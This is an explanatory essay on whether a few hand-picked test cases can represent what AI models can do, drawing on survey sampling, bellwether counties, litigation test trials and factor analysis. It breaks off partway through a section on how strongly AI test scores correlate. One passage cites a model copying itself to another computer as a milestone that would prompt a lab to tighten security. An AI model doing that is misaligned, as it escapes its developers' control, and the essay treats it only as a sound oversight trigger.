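# Can a Few Hand-Chosen Test Cases Represent What AI Can and Cannot Do?

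## What a bellwether case is and what "representative" can mean

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by a handful of test cases they picked themselves. A programmer might ask every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and judge the model by the picture. A mathematician may use ten problems, and a journalist may use one embarrassing mistake. Each draws a conclusion about a great many tasks from very few. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the chosen tasks relate to all the others. Statisticians have debated this question since the 1890s, mostly about samples of people and households.

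An AI model is a program that turns an input, the prompt, into an output such as text, a picture or code. Developers train the model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They run it on a very large collection of examples, the training data, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs come close to what the examples contain. A test is a task given to the finished model, together with a way of judging the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

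A bellwether case is one that someone chooses because they expect its result to indicate the results of many others in a population, meaning all the tasks or situations to which they want a conclusion to apply. They choose it by judgement rather than by chance, which is called hand selection or, in statistics, purposive selection. They may expect a model that succeeds on this case to succeed on the others, or a model that fails on it to fail on the others, but one case won't necessarily support both predictions.

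### From the sheep to the software project

A bellwether was originally a wether, or castrated ram, that led the flock. Shepherds hung a bell around his neck so that they always knew where he was, according to World Wide Words, a website on the history of English. The word now means an indicator of where the rest are heading, and American courts use it for test trials picked out of a mass of similar lawsuits. Shepherds could find the flock by the bell because the flock followed the wether. Test cases do not follow one another, so one can indicate the others only if something else links them.

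Software analytics, the field that uses data from past software projects to predict things like where bugs will turn up, has a formal version of the idea. Its researchers found that their conclusions changed with each new project they studied. In one earlier study of 622 pairs of projects, a bug predictor built on the first project worked on the second in only 4% of pairs. A predictor could also work in only one direction. One built on data from the Firefox browser was useful for Internet Explorer, but the reverse failed. Krishna and Menzies (2017), in *Bellwethers*, proposed looking for the one project whose data best predicts all the others, instead of looking for conclusions that hold everywhere.

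Krishna and Menzies take every pair of projects in a community, build a predictor on one, apply it to the other, and score the predictions. If one project yields the best predictions for a majority of the rest, it is the bellwether. If a statistical test cannot separate the projects' scores, the community has none. They use the bellwether's predictor on new projects, monitor its predictions, and restart the search once these become statistically poorer than before. They found bellwethers for three of the four kinds of prediction they tried: bugs, development effort, and "code smells", which are surface signs of bad design. The evidence was unsatisfactory for the fourth, how long a reported issue takes to close. The code-smell result deserves some caution because each data set there held between 8 and 27 samples, and with so few, a project can easily come out best by luck.

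A bellwether can also be a group of cases. Mensah, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction*, concluded that a set of about 50 to 80 exemplary past projects, none more than two years old, was the best basis for estimating a new project's effort. They credit Chen and colleagues with first using the concept in computer science, to predict a product's annual sales from a subset of its sales data that was cheap to collect.

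These researchers use the bellwether's data to build a predictor, whereas someone testing an AI model only looks at the model's result on the case. More importantly, researchers in software analytics call a project a bellwether only after comparing it with all the others, and they keep checking it afterwards. The person with the favourite drawing prompt usually expects the prompt to be representative without having made such a comparison.

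### Other cases that people pick, and how they differ

A random sample is selected by chance, and each member of the population has a known probability of being included. For example, a company could grade its chatbot's answers on a random sample of last month's use by drawing 500 conversations with a random number generator. Another random draw would have served as well, whereas an argument from a bellwether depends entirely on which case is used.

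A typical case, such as a request to make an email more polite, is near the middle of the population. Social investigators once relied heavily on such cases. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes nineteenth-century studies that collected information only on typical people, following the statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man". But a typical case can be a poor bellwether, because if every current model rewrites the email well, the result doesn't show where the models differ.

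The hardest case, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, has a different weakness. A model that solves it probably has strong mathematical ability, and one may infer that it can solve easier problems too, as long as what is hard for people is also hard for the model. But the tester learns almost nothing when a model fails, because nearly every other model fails too.

A counterexample can disprove a general claim without being representative of other cases. If someone says that a model never miscounts the letters in a word, a single miscount makes the claim false. That miscount doesn't show how many other words the model would get wrong, but people who share a famous blunder often treat it as if it did.

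An early-warning milestone is meant to show when something more serious may follow. A laboratory might decide in advance to tighten its security when a model first manages, in a controlled test, to copy itself to another computer. The laboratory cares much more about what may come after that event than about what share of other tasks the model can do on the same day. One task can fill more than one of these roles, which is partly why people confuse them. For example, a hard problem that began as a milestone becomes, after the first success, evidence about mathematics in general.

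### Five meanings of "representative"

People who defend a chosen case often call it representative. In a series of papers in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied what people meant by the word in scientific and everyday writing. They identified nine meanings and, as Ochsner (2021) recounts in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, found more confusion in statistical texts than in newspapers. In one of the nine, the writer uses the word to praise the data without offering evidence. Five of the others matter for AI tests.

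The most ambitious is the miniature, a sample with the same proportions as the whole. Nobody can build a complete one. Ochsner repeats a calculation by Gilbert and colleagues, who described people by just eight traits, among them sex, region, family size and income level, with two to six categories each. Multiplying the categories gives

$$2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 57{,}600$$

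different combinations, and one person for each would still hardly be enough. So a miniature always matches on a few traits that somebody selected, and the match on everything else is a hope. A test set for a chatbot might have the right mix of languages and subjects and still contain only short, well-spelled questions.

"Representative" can also mean typical. But a case is typical in some respects and odd in others, and it may not stay typical. For example, a state that votes like the whole country in one election can vote differently from it in the next.

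A third meaning is coverage, where the sample includes at least one member of every relevant part of the population, in whatever proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare it to Noah's Ark and contrast it with the miniature, because a sample that aims at one will usually miss the other. They found that of 108 papers introducing new data sets in a dedicated track of a major 2021 machine-learning conference, 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to the miniature. At a computer-vision conference the same year, the counts were 27 and 10 out of 32. (A paper could appeal to both.) A benchmark with one task from each of twenty subjects counts the rarest subject as heavily as the most common, so its average score does not estimate the average over what people actually ask.

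The fourth meaning concerns how a sample is chosen. A sample is representative if no selective force favoured some members of the population over others. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace a version of this to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word to the sampling method instead of to any one sample. The guarantee holds only on average, over many draws, so a particular random sample can still be lopsided. But the method protects against errors that adding more cases does not fix. In a Dutch survey that Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009) examined in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. People with at least one foreign-born parent made up 15.0% of those the survey set out to reach, but only 12.9% of respondents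 after one month and 12.5% after two, so the larger set of respondents was less accurate.

Hand-chosen cases cannot be representative in this fourth sense, because the chooser's judgement is itself a selective force. Their defenders need another sense, and the most promising is a fifth: good enough for a stated purpose. Ochsner argues that representativeness is a property of the estimate someone wants to make, not of the data, so the same data set can be biased for one question and sound for another. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard make a similar point about small sets that do not resemble the population. Such a set can show that something people thought absent exists, or that something they thought universal is sometimes missing, but it cannot support further conclusions about the whole.

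### Four claims that a few cases might support

If the purpose of a test determines whether its cases are representative, testers need to state that purpose. People who test AI models on a few cases usually want to show one of four things: that a model can do something at all, how often it does it, which of two models is better, or whether models are improving. A made-up example shows how much these differ. An office has 1,000 tasks for an AI model, 900 of them routine and 100 hard. An employee picks ten of the hard ones as a test, and each model happens to do exactly as well on those ten as on hard tasks generally.

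| | Routine tasks done (of 900) | Hard tasks done (of 100) | All tasks done (of 1,000) | Score on the ten chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 882 | 20 | 902 | 2 |
| Model B | 882 | 60 | 942 | 6 |
| Successor to B | 810 | 70 | 880 | 7 |

The ten tasks show that Model A can do some hard tasks, since it did two of them and one success would have been enough. A score of zero would have left open whether it could do an eleventh. But the ten tasks are a poor guide to how often a model fails. Model B failed four of them and only 58 of the full 1,000, so a reader who took the test as a failure rate would expect 40% when the true rate is 5.8%.

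The ten tasks rank A and B correctly because the two models are equally good at the routine work that the employee left out, although the set exaggerates the gap between them from 4 percentage points to 40. An employee who used the same tasks to compare B with its successor would wrongly report progress. The successor does a little better on hard tasks but clearly worse on routine ones, so the test score rises from 6 to 7 while the total number of tasks done falls by 62.

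A and B would each have scored about 98% on ten routine tasks instead. That is much closer to their true overall rates of 90.2% and 94.2%, but the employee could not have told the two models apart.

Measuring improvement involves running the same cases on newer models, which developers built after the cases became known. A claim of improvement therefore also requires that the cases still represent the population, whatever the developers did in the meantime.

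### The missing list of tasks

The office example was easy because it began with a list. Survey statisticians distinguish the population from the sampling frame, which is the list they draw from. A phone book, for example, might be the sampling frame for a city's households. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, point out that no suitable list exists for much of what software researchers study, and they found random sampling to be rare in the field. They also show that a random draw may achieve little without such a list. In their example, a researcher studying the documents that accompany software keeps only open-source projects, then only those on the code-sharing site GitHub, then only those in English, and finally picks fifty at random. Baltes and Ralph question whether the random last step makes the sample good if the earlier steps have already excluded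 99% of the population.

This problem is severe for general-purpose AI models. People use the same model to draft contracts, debug programs and talk through a divorce, and nobody has a list of all such tasks. A company's request log is a usable sampling frame for what its current customers ask, but it omits tasks people have stopped requesting because the model used to fail at them, and tasks they will only think of once models improve. It is also unclear what counts as one task. "Write a letter" could count as one task or ten thousand, depending on how finely someone divides it, and that choice changes every percentage calculated from the tasks.

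Even if someone produced the list, they would still have to decide how much each task counts, and with the office's figures, this decision can reverse the result. If every task counts equally, Model B beats its successor by 94.2% to 88.0%. If the 100 hard tasks together count as much as the 900 routine ones together, the successor wins by 80% to 79%. When hard tasks carry a share $w$ of the total weight, B scores $98 - 38w$ and the successor $90 - 20w$, so the successor scores higher if $w$ exceeds $4/9$, or about 44%.

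Further testing of the two models cannot establish what $w$ should be. One could weight tasks by how often people request them, by the money or time at stake, or by the harm a mistake would do. A hospital where a wrong dose matters more than a thousand badly written emails has good reason to choose different weights from an advertising agency. If it does, the cases that represent the hospital's population of tasks will be a poor guide to the agency's.

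## What censuses, elections and courts show about choosing cases by hand

A hand-chosen case can mislead people even when nobody has prepared for it. Census officials, election reporters and judges chose cases by judgement long before anyone tested an AI model, and they ran into three problems. Some matched their cases to the population on a few traits and missed the traits that mattered. Others relied on cases that had matched the overall result in the past, and mistook luck for a real link. In the courts, the people who chose the cases often had a stake in the result.

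### The Italian districts

In 1926 Italy's statistical office was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census, which held the answers of individual families. It wanted to keep about 15% of the sheets for future research, and Corrado Gini and his colleague Galvani had to choose which ones. Neyman (1934) described their method in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*.

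Gini and Galvani could have sampled from Italy's 8,354 communes, but they thought it would be hard to choose among so many by judgement. They used the 214 districts instead and planned to keep 29. They considered drawing the 29 at random but rejected the idea after calculating that the average income in a random draw had only about an 8% chance of falling within a narrow margin of the national average. Neyman remarked in a footnote that their choice of unit seemed to have determined their method in advance. With only 29 large districts, a few unusually rich ones can skew the sample. The same fraction of the communes would have been about 1,130 units spread over the country.

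So they picked, by hand, 29 districts whose averages on seven important traits came as close as possible to the nation's. *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (Langel and Tillé, 2011) reports that they then found the sample matched the nation very poorly on most other traits.

This is less surprising given that there are about $6 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 29 districts out of 214. Even if only one set in a billion matches the nation on seven averages, more than $10^{26}$ sets do, and they can differ widely on everything that nobody checked.

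Matching does help with a trait that is closely tied to the matched ones. Statisticians call a sample balanced if it matches the population on chosen traits. For samples that are both balanced and random, Langel and Tillé explain, the only sampling variance left is the part that the matched traits can't predict. If $R$ is the correlation between the trait of interest and the best prediction from the matched traits, the share of the variance that remains is roughly

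$$1 - R^2.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance remains, but with a correlation of 0.3, 91% remains and the matching has achieved almost nothing. Gini and Galvani were saving the sheets for future research questions, so they couldn't know how strong the correlation would be. Similarly, giving a chatbot test the right mix of subjects and languages helps only if subject and language predict where the chatbot fails.

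The statistician Frank Yates also noticed that people who want a sample to match the national averages tend to pick units that are themselves close to average, so their sample varies less than the population does. A sample of near-average districts would understate the gap between Italy's richest and poorest places even if its average income were correct.

Galvani himself came to prefer random selection. According to Langel and Tillé, he wrote in 1951 that a hand-picked sample can't be considered representative for any trait its makers did not use to pick it.

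### Neyman's argument for drawing at random

When Gini and Galvani made their choice, random and purposive selection were about equally respected. A commission of the International Statistical Institute, with Gini among its members, had just reported that each method had advantages and defects. Neyman's paper shifted opinion strongly towards random selection. *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023) describes how most national statistical offices have since adopted random sampling for their major surveys, though hand selection remains common in other fields.

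In Neyman's argument, someone draws districts at random to estimate a national average, $\theta$. The method of drawing determines the probability of every possible sample, so for any hypothetical population one can calculate how widely the sample averages would scatter if the draw were repeated many times. The sample also provides an estimate of this scatter, the standard error $s$. A published table then gives a number $t$ such that the sample average, $\theta'$, falls within $t$ standard errors of $\theta$ in, for example, 99 draws out of 100.

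The last step only turns this statement around. If $\theta'$ is within $ts$ of $\theta$, then $\theta$ is within $ts$ of $\theta'$. So the claim

$$\theta' - ts < \theta < \theta' + ts$$

is true in 99 draws out of 100, whatever the true average happens to be. Neyman called this range a confidence interval.

Until then, statisticians had usually thought they must first assume how probable different populations were. Arthur Bowley, who had written the standard theory of the subject, warned that his own conclusions from this approach depended on assumptions that are "difficult to verify". Neyman needed no such assumption, because all the probabilities in his argument come from the random draw of the sample. He credited the statistician R. A. Fisher with this solution.

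Gini and Galvani chose their 29 Italian districts by hand, so the other possible sets of 29 had no known probability of selection. Without those probabilities, they could not calculate how much estimates would vary between possible samples, and so had no standard error. Their sample might still have been excellent, but nobody could tell from it how far off it was likely to be. They learned of the bad matches only because they could compare the sample with the full census. People who test an AI model on a few favourite tasks have no complete set of results to compare them with.

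Neyman also showed that a miniature of the population is usually not the most accurate sample of its size. It is better to draw more heavily from groups whose members differ a lot from one another. The best number to draw from a group is proportional to

$$N_h \times S_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of members in group $h$ and $S_h$ measures how much they vary. Suppose a country has 900 villages that are much alike and 100 towns that vary nine times as much. Both products come to 900, so the best sample has as many towns as villages. The statistician then weights the results back to the true proportions. People can therefore use their judgement to decide which groups deserve the most attention, as long as chance picks the members and someone does the weighting. The employee who tested models on ten hard tasks, in the office example earlier, skipped both of those steps.

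Neyman's result holds "whatever the unknown properties of the population", according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, but only if the sample is large enough. Neyman thought the interval was a good approximation for fairly lopsided populations once a sample had about 15 members. He did not consider this a limitation in social research, where samples were much larger.

Random selection is less reliable for someone who can examine only five cases. Suppose half of Italy's 214 districts have incomes above the median and half below it. Five districts drawn at random will all come from the same half about 6% of the time, and at least four of the five will do so about 37% of the time. With 29 districts, the chance that four-fifths or more come from one half is less than one in 2,000. If incomes follow a bell curve, the confidence interval is about four times as wide for five districts as for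 29, so the user can at least see that the smaller sample is nearly useless.

This gives people with very small samples a fair reason to use judgement, since they can at least avoid picking five districts from the same region. They can still use chance, though. Yates suggested drawing a random sample, then drawing more units at random, each as a possible replacement for one already in the sample. The statistician accepts a replacement only if it improves the match on the chosen traits. Langel and Tillé describe later methods that combine balance and chance more rigorously, but none can guarantee a match on traits that nobody included.

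### The counties that always pick the winner

Instead of matching traits, people can choose a case by its record, as American reporters do with counties that keep voting for the winning presidential candidate. Ferry County, in Washington State, chose the winner in every presidential election from 1960 to 2004. National news magazines and radio mentioned its streak in the weeks before the 2008 election, but the county then voted for John McCain, who lost to Barack Obama. The statistician Edward Tufte had been warning about such counties for more than thirty years, and an article he reposts in *Data mining coincidences* (Tufte, 2008) quotes him calling them "the B.S. of coincidence."

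A long streak seems to need an explanation, but luck will produce many of them if there are enough counties. The United States has about 3,100. Suppose that each one sides with the national winner with probability 0.7, and that neither its past results nor those of other counties make any difference. The expected number with ten hits in a row is

$$3{,}100 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 88.$$

In the eleventh election, about 62 of these 88 will be right again, the same 70% as everywhere else, so a reporter gains nothing by choosing to visit one of them.

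The real counts vary far more than this. *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, 2022) reports that 25 counties had backed the winner in ten straight elections as of 1980, 81 as of 2000, and only one, Clallam County in Washington State, as of 2020. More than 7% of all counties, over 200, backed the winner in all ten elections from 1920 to 1956. County results are not independent of one another, as coin flips are. Most rural counties now vote Republican every time, and the Democrats' votes are concentrated in cities. Joe Biden won in 2020 with only 17% of counties, so that election ended most of the remaining streaks. The number of "bellwethers" depends heavily on how the parties' support is spread and who wins, and much less on anything special about the counties.

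To tell whether a county's record reflects more than luck, one has to choose the county first and then see how it does in a later election. Tufte and his student Richard Sun did this in 1975, in *Are There Bellwether Electoral Districts?* They concluded that there are none, "at least not if they are chosen before the fact", and that counties with perfect records were a curiosity best forgotten. Gimpel and colleagues repeated the test for the elections from 1932 to 2020. A county that had picked ten winners in a row was only about 3 percentage points more likely than others to pick the next one. After seven in a row, the advantage was about 5 points, but counties that had picked two or five in a row were slightly less likely than others to pick the next winner.

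A group of counties with long streaks could include a few real bellwethers even if the group's advantage is only 3 points. Suppose that 30 of the 3,100 counties match the winner with probability 0.95, while the rest do so with probability 0.7. After ten elections, about 18 of the 30 still have perfect records, but so do about 87 ordinary counties. Together, the counties with perfect records will be right about 74% of the time in the next election, compared with 70% for ordinary counties. A reporter couldn't tell from the streaks which ones were the real bellwethers.

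Tufte and Sun also tried two stricter kinds of record, which Gimpel and colleagues tested again:

- A barometric county comes within 2.5 percentage points of the national result each time.
- A swingometric county shifts from one election to the next by about as much as the nation does, also within 2.5 points, whichever party it favours.

The barometric counties did better than the perfect pickers. Tufte and Sun found 35 counties that had stayed close to the national vote in all eight elections from 1936 to 1964. In 1968, 14 of them came within 2.5 points again, 10 more came within 5, and the other 11 missed by more. In the newer data, a county that had been close in both 2012 and 2016 had a 47% chance of being close again in 2020, compared with 2% for other counties. The 47% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 71%, but even the low end is far above 2%.

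One reason is that a county is much less likely to match the national vote share closely by luck than to pick the winner. In the elections since 1932, usually well under a tenth of counties came that close. If each county had an independent 6% chance each time, fewer than one in 3,100 would do it three times in a row. The link also arises because counties' votes tend to change slowly and recent national elections have all been close, so an evenly divided county stays near the national result without following it. Gimpel and colleagues suggest that these counties may have become better guides because recent elections have had smaller swings. If so, they could stop being good guides after one landslide. A county can also come within 2.5 points of the national result in a close election and still vote for the loser.

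The two studies disagree somewhat about swingometric counties. Tufte reported some evidence that they had predictive value, though too little for a reliable forecast. With five more decades of elections, Gimpel and colleagues found no relationship between matching past swings and matching the next one. Minnehaha County in South Dakota had matched six swings in a row by 2020. By their estimate, that record does not help predict whether the county will match the seventh, even though it looks like sensitivity to national opinion.

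The counties that voted for the winner ten times in a row did not resemble the country, although people sometimes defend bellwethers as miniatures of it. They were 95% white on average, against 86% for the other counties, and they were more thinly populated and had slightly higher turnout. A case can therefore have a perfect record without resembling the population, and resembling it would not guarantee a perfect record.

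Anyone with a favourite AI prompt can make the same mistake. If 1,000 people each have one, and each prompt has an even chance of identifying the better of two models, about 31 people will see their prompt get five comparisons right in a row. Those people are the most likely to tell others about their prompt. Checking the winner on new data, as the software researchers did, partly guards against this.

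### How American courts choose test trials

Nobody gained from the choice of county in the counties example, but American courts often let lawyers choose the cases, and lawyers do gain from which ones are chosen.

When thousands of people sue the same company over the same product, a federal panel can send all their lawsuits to one judge for the stages before trial. This arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, dates from 1968 and has at times made up more than 40% of federal civil cases. Each lawsuit remains separate and is supposed to return to its original court for trial, but more than 98% end before that judge, mostly in a settlement or a dismissal. To settle, the two sides need some idea of what the claims are worth, so the judge holds bellwether trials of a few of the lawsuits. The verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but lawyers use them to price the remaining claims.

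*Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* (Song, 2025) describes how choosing cases by hand can go wrong. About 3,000 people had claims against General Motors over a faulty ignition switch, and the judge ordered six trials. The first claim collapsed because the plaintiff had committed perjury, and the second because the plaintiff could not prove that the defect caused the harm. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer then settled most of the remaining claims based on these two results. Other plaintiffs objected that a stranger's perjury was irrelevant to their own injuries, but the court overruled them.

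In some litigations each side picks cases for trial, and in others the judge picks them or draws them at random. Many judges mix these methods. In the litigation over the blood thinner Xarelto, each side picked ten cases and the judge picked twenty, then four of those forty were drawn at random for trial. In the lawsuits over Medtronic's heart defibrillators, the parties first sorted the plaintiffs into categories. The court then drew cases at random from the categories and let each side strike some.

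The federal courts' guide recommends random selection, but most courts don't follow it. In the sample from *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (Helland and Yun, 2025), the two sides chose cases in over half of the litigations, and only 27% involved any random element.

If the plaintiffs pick the most sympathetic victims and the company picks the weakest claims, their choices cancel out only if the best and worst claims lie equally far from the average. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, of which 900 are worth \$20,000 each, 90 are worth \$200,000 each and 10 are worth \$3 million each. The average claim is worth \$66,000. If each side picks the two cases that favor it most, the four trials will average \$1.51 million, about 23 times the average for all claims.

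The one direct test of what the parties pick is by Brown, Holian and Ghosh (2014), who compared the cases each side chose in a single multidistrict litigation with what a random draw would be expected to produce. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' choices differed significantly from random selection and the defendants' did not. One litigation is thin evidence and can't show that plaintiffs' lawyers are generally more biased, but it does count against the idea that the two sides' biases are equal and opposite. There is no more reason to expect balance from putting a company's showcase of its AI model's best answers next to a critic's collection of its worst.

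### Why a random draw may not reach the jury

Drawing the cases at random does not solve the problem, because both sides can still remove cases after the draw. A company can settle a claim it expects to lose, and plaintiffs can drop one they expect to lose. Suppose a judge draws three strong claims, four middling ones and three weak ones. If the company settles the three strong claims and the plaintiffs drop none, juries will see only middling and weak claims, and their verdicts will make the whole group look less valuable than it is. Helland and Yun report that plaintiffs dropped 15 of the 16 cases selected for bellwether trials in the litigation over a knee implant made by Zimmer.

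The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Lexecon* also limits which cases the judge in charge can choose for trial. The judge may not try a case that came from another district unless both sides agree. Without that agreement, the judge can choose only from cases filed in the judge's own district, and their facts may differ from those of the other cases. In survey terms, the sampling frame then leaves out much of the population.

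Some practitioners think that the cases that drop out do little damage. A Duke University guide that Helland and Yun quote argues that cases which settle or collapse along the way are "important data points" about the whole group. This seems right. If a quarter of the randomly drawn plaintiffs have no medical records, probably about a quarter of the others have none. But people can only use this information if someone records every drawn case and why it ended, and companies often keep settlement terms confidential.

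A settlement also doesn't show that the trials were representative. Helland and Yun estimate that starting a bellwether process raises the share of cases resolved by 13% to 25%, but they point out that this may be simply because it shows both sides that the judge is serious about ending the litigation. If so, a badly chosen set of trials could resolve about as many cases as a well-chosen set but leave plaintiffs with the wrong amounts.

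Song would use the trials only to estimate the total value of the settlement. The court would draw the cases at random, from the whole pool or from groups within it. The lawyers would then divide the total among the plaintiffs using other information about each person. A handful of trials can't settle whether a product harmed each of 3,000 people, but estimating the total requires much less evidence.

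### Using two opponents to pick a fair sample

The lawyers on both sides know far more about the claims than the judge does, but a random draw makes no use of that knowledge. To use it, Cohen and colleagues propose the Quantile Mechanism, in which one side divides the cases into groups and the other side picks one case from each group. It resembles two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

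In one example, a court wants three of nine cases, ranked from 1 (least favourable to the plaintiffs) to 9 (most favourable). For these numbers, the rule requires one side to form one group of two cases and two groups of three, and to leave one case out.

Suppose the plaintiffs divide the cases into groups, knowing that the company will take the lowest-ranked case from each. A high-ranked case is wasted if it shares a group with a very low one, so the plaintiffs keep their best cases together. They put the very best in the smallest group, where the fewest are wasted. They leave out case 1 and form three groups: 9 and 8; 7, 6 and 5; and 4, 3 and 2. The company picks 8, 5 and 2.

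If the company divides instead, it reasons the same way from the other end. Its groups are 1 and 2, then 3, 4 and 5, then 6, 7 and 8, and it leaves out case 9. The plaintiffs take the highest-ranked case in each group, which again gives 2, 5 and 8. Three equal groups would not work as well, because the result would then depend on who divides:

| Group sizes | Who divides | Groups, by rank | Cases the other side picks |
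|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 3 | Plaintiffs | 8–9, 5–7, 2–4 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 2, 3 and 3 | Company | 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | Plaintiffs | 7–9, 4–6, 1–3 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | Company | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 3, 6, 9 |

Explaining why 2, 5 and 8 is the best choice requires a measure of how well a sample fits the population. Cohen and colleagues use three, and the simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It is the largest difference, across all ranks, between the share of the sample at or below a rank and the share of the population at or below it. The distance is $1/9$ for 2, 5 and 8. It is $2/9$ for 1, 4 and 7, because a third of that sample is at rank 1, compared with a ninth of the population.

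The best position for the lowest pick follows from a short calculation. Let there be $n$ cases and $k$ picks, and put the lowest pick at rank $r$. Just below it, the population is ahead of the sample by $(r-1)/n$. At rank $r$ itself, the sample jumps to $1/k$ and is ahead by $1/k - r/n$. Moving the pick up makes the first gap larger, and moving it down makes the second one larger, so the best place is where they are equal:

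$$\frac{r-1}{n} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{r}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{k} + 1\right).$$

With nine cases and three picks, $r = 2$, and each later pick is $n/k = 3$ ranks higher, at 5 and 8. Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever $n/k$ is an odd number, no other sample of the same size does as well on any of the three measures, unless it consists of equally ranked cases. A random draw of three from the nine has a 1 in 84 chance of producing this best sample. In a simulation they ran, the mechanism picked 12 items from a population of 972. A random sample needed about 259 items to fit the population equally well on average.

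This striking gain comes from the parties' knowledge, so it depends on several assumptions. Both sides must know the full ranking, and each must know that the other knows it. Their preferences must also be opposed, so that any case that is better for one is worse for the other. Cohen and colleagues show that if the two sides' preferences differ without being opposed, each side does at least as well by its own standards as it would against a true opponent. But the sample may then be less representative, and people who have no part in the choice might mind that more than the two sides do.

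The measures also depend only on the cases' ranks, not on how much the cases differ in size. Suppose eight of the nine claims are worth \$10,000, \$20,000 and so on up to \$80,000, and the ninth is worth \$5 million. The mechanism picks the claims worth \$20,000, \$50,000 and \$80,000, which average \$50,000. The true average is about \$596,000, because nearly all the money is in the one claim that the mechanism never picks. Song wants a total settlement value, and this estimate of it would be far too low. A random draw of three would be right on average, but any single draw would also be far off, since it would either miss the \$5 million claim or count it much too heavily. A sensible court would avoid both problems by valuing that claim separately.

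Cohen and colleagues have a variant for when only one side knows the ranking. That side divides the cases into equal groups, and one case is drawn at random from each. However the side forms the groups, the average value of the drawn cases will equal the true average over repeated draws, so it can't tilt the result in its favour. The grouping affects only how much the result varies from draw to draw. The variation is smallest when the side sorts the cases honestly by value, so a side that dislikes risk has a reason to do that. This version no longer guarantees the ranks of the selected cases, but the giant claim now has the same one-in-three chance of selection as any other claim.

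The mechanism has passed mathematical and simulated tests, but real litigation would add difficulties that those tests leave out. A company could still settle case 8 after the plaintiffs picked it. The nine cases are also ranked only by how much they favour each side, while a judge may want the trials to cover different injuries, age groups and state laws. If cases 2, 5 and 8 all involved elderly men from Ohio, the court would match the population very well on one trait and repeat Gini and Galvani's mistake on the others. A developer and a critic of an AI model would face the same problem if they used the mechanism to choose test tasks, and they would first have to agree on how hard each task is.

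## Why a few tests can predict many others

Gini and Galvani's districts matched Italy on seven traits but not on most others. Many AI researchers expect a better result from a few well-chosen tests, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others too. The case for relying on a few tests has four premises:

1. Across models, results on different tasks rise and fall together.
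2. A few underlying abilities explain most of this pattern.
3. A few tests are enough to measure those abilities.
4. The pattern also holds for new models, and for tasks they have not yet attempted.

If all four are true, someone who wants a new model's scores on a hundred tests can run five and calculate the other 95. The five scores only have to vary with the others from model to model, so the tests themselves don't have to be similar.

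### How one number can recover a whole table

Suppose four models take four tests and get these scores out of 100:

| | Algebra | Coding | Law | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 30 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Model X | 50 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Model Y | 70 | 45 | 80 | 15 |
| Model Z | 90 | 60 | 90 | 20 |

One number per model, its ability $\theta$, is enough to recover all sixteen scores. If the four models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores are $10 + 20\theta$ in algebra, $15\theta$ in coding, $50 + 10\theta$ in law and $5\theta$ in puzzles. If a fifth model takes only the algebra test and scores 60, its ability must be 2.5, so it should get 37.5 in coding, 75 in law and 12.5 in puzzles. In this example, the algebra score predicts the other three exactly, even though algebra scores are very different from puzzle scores.

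Mathematicians call a table like this low-rank. Once you subtract each test's average, each remaining number is the product of one number for the model and one for the test. For example, Model Z's ability is 1.5 units above average, and each unit adds 20 points in algebra, so Z scores 30 points above the algebra average of 60. If models differ in two abilities, each remaining number is the sum of two such products.

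Real scores never fit this neatly. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence tests, finds the few hidden numbers, called factors, that best account for the correlations between tests, and treats the rest as specific to each test. A model's general ability is the part of its performance that rises and falls together across many tasks, and its case-specific skill is the part that doesn't carry over from one case to others. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of the variation in the table as possible. Researchers usually report the percentage of variance that the first factor or component explains, which would be 100% for the table above.

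This percentage depends mostly on how strongly the tests correlate. If each pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. A high percentage is therefore largely a restatement of the first premise, not separate evidence that one ability causes the correlations.

### How strongly AI test scores correlate

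In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test data. Researchers began applying the same methods to language models in about 2023. That year, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac then studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor, which explained about 66% of the variance according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

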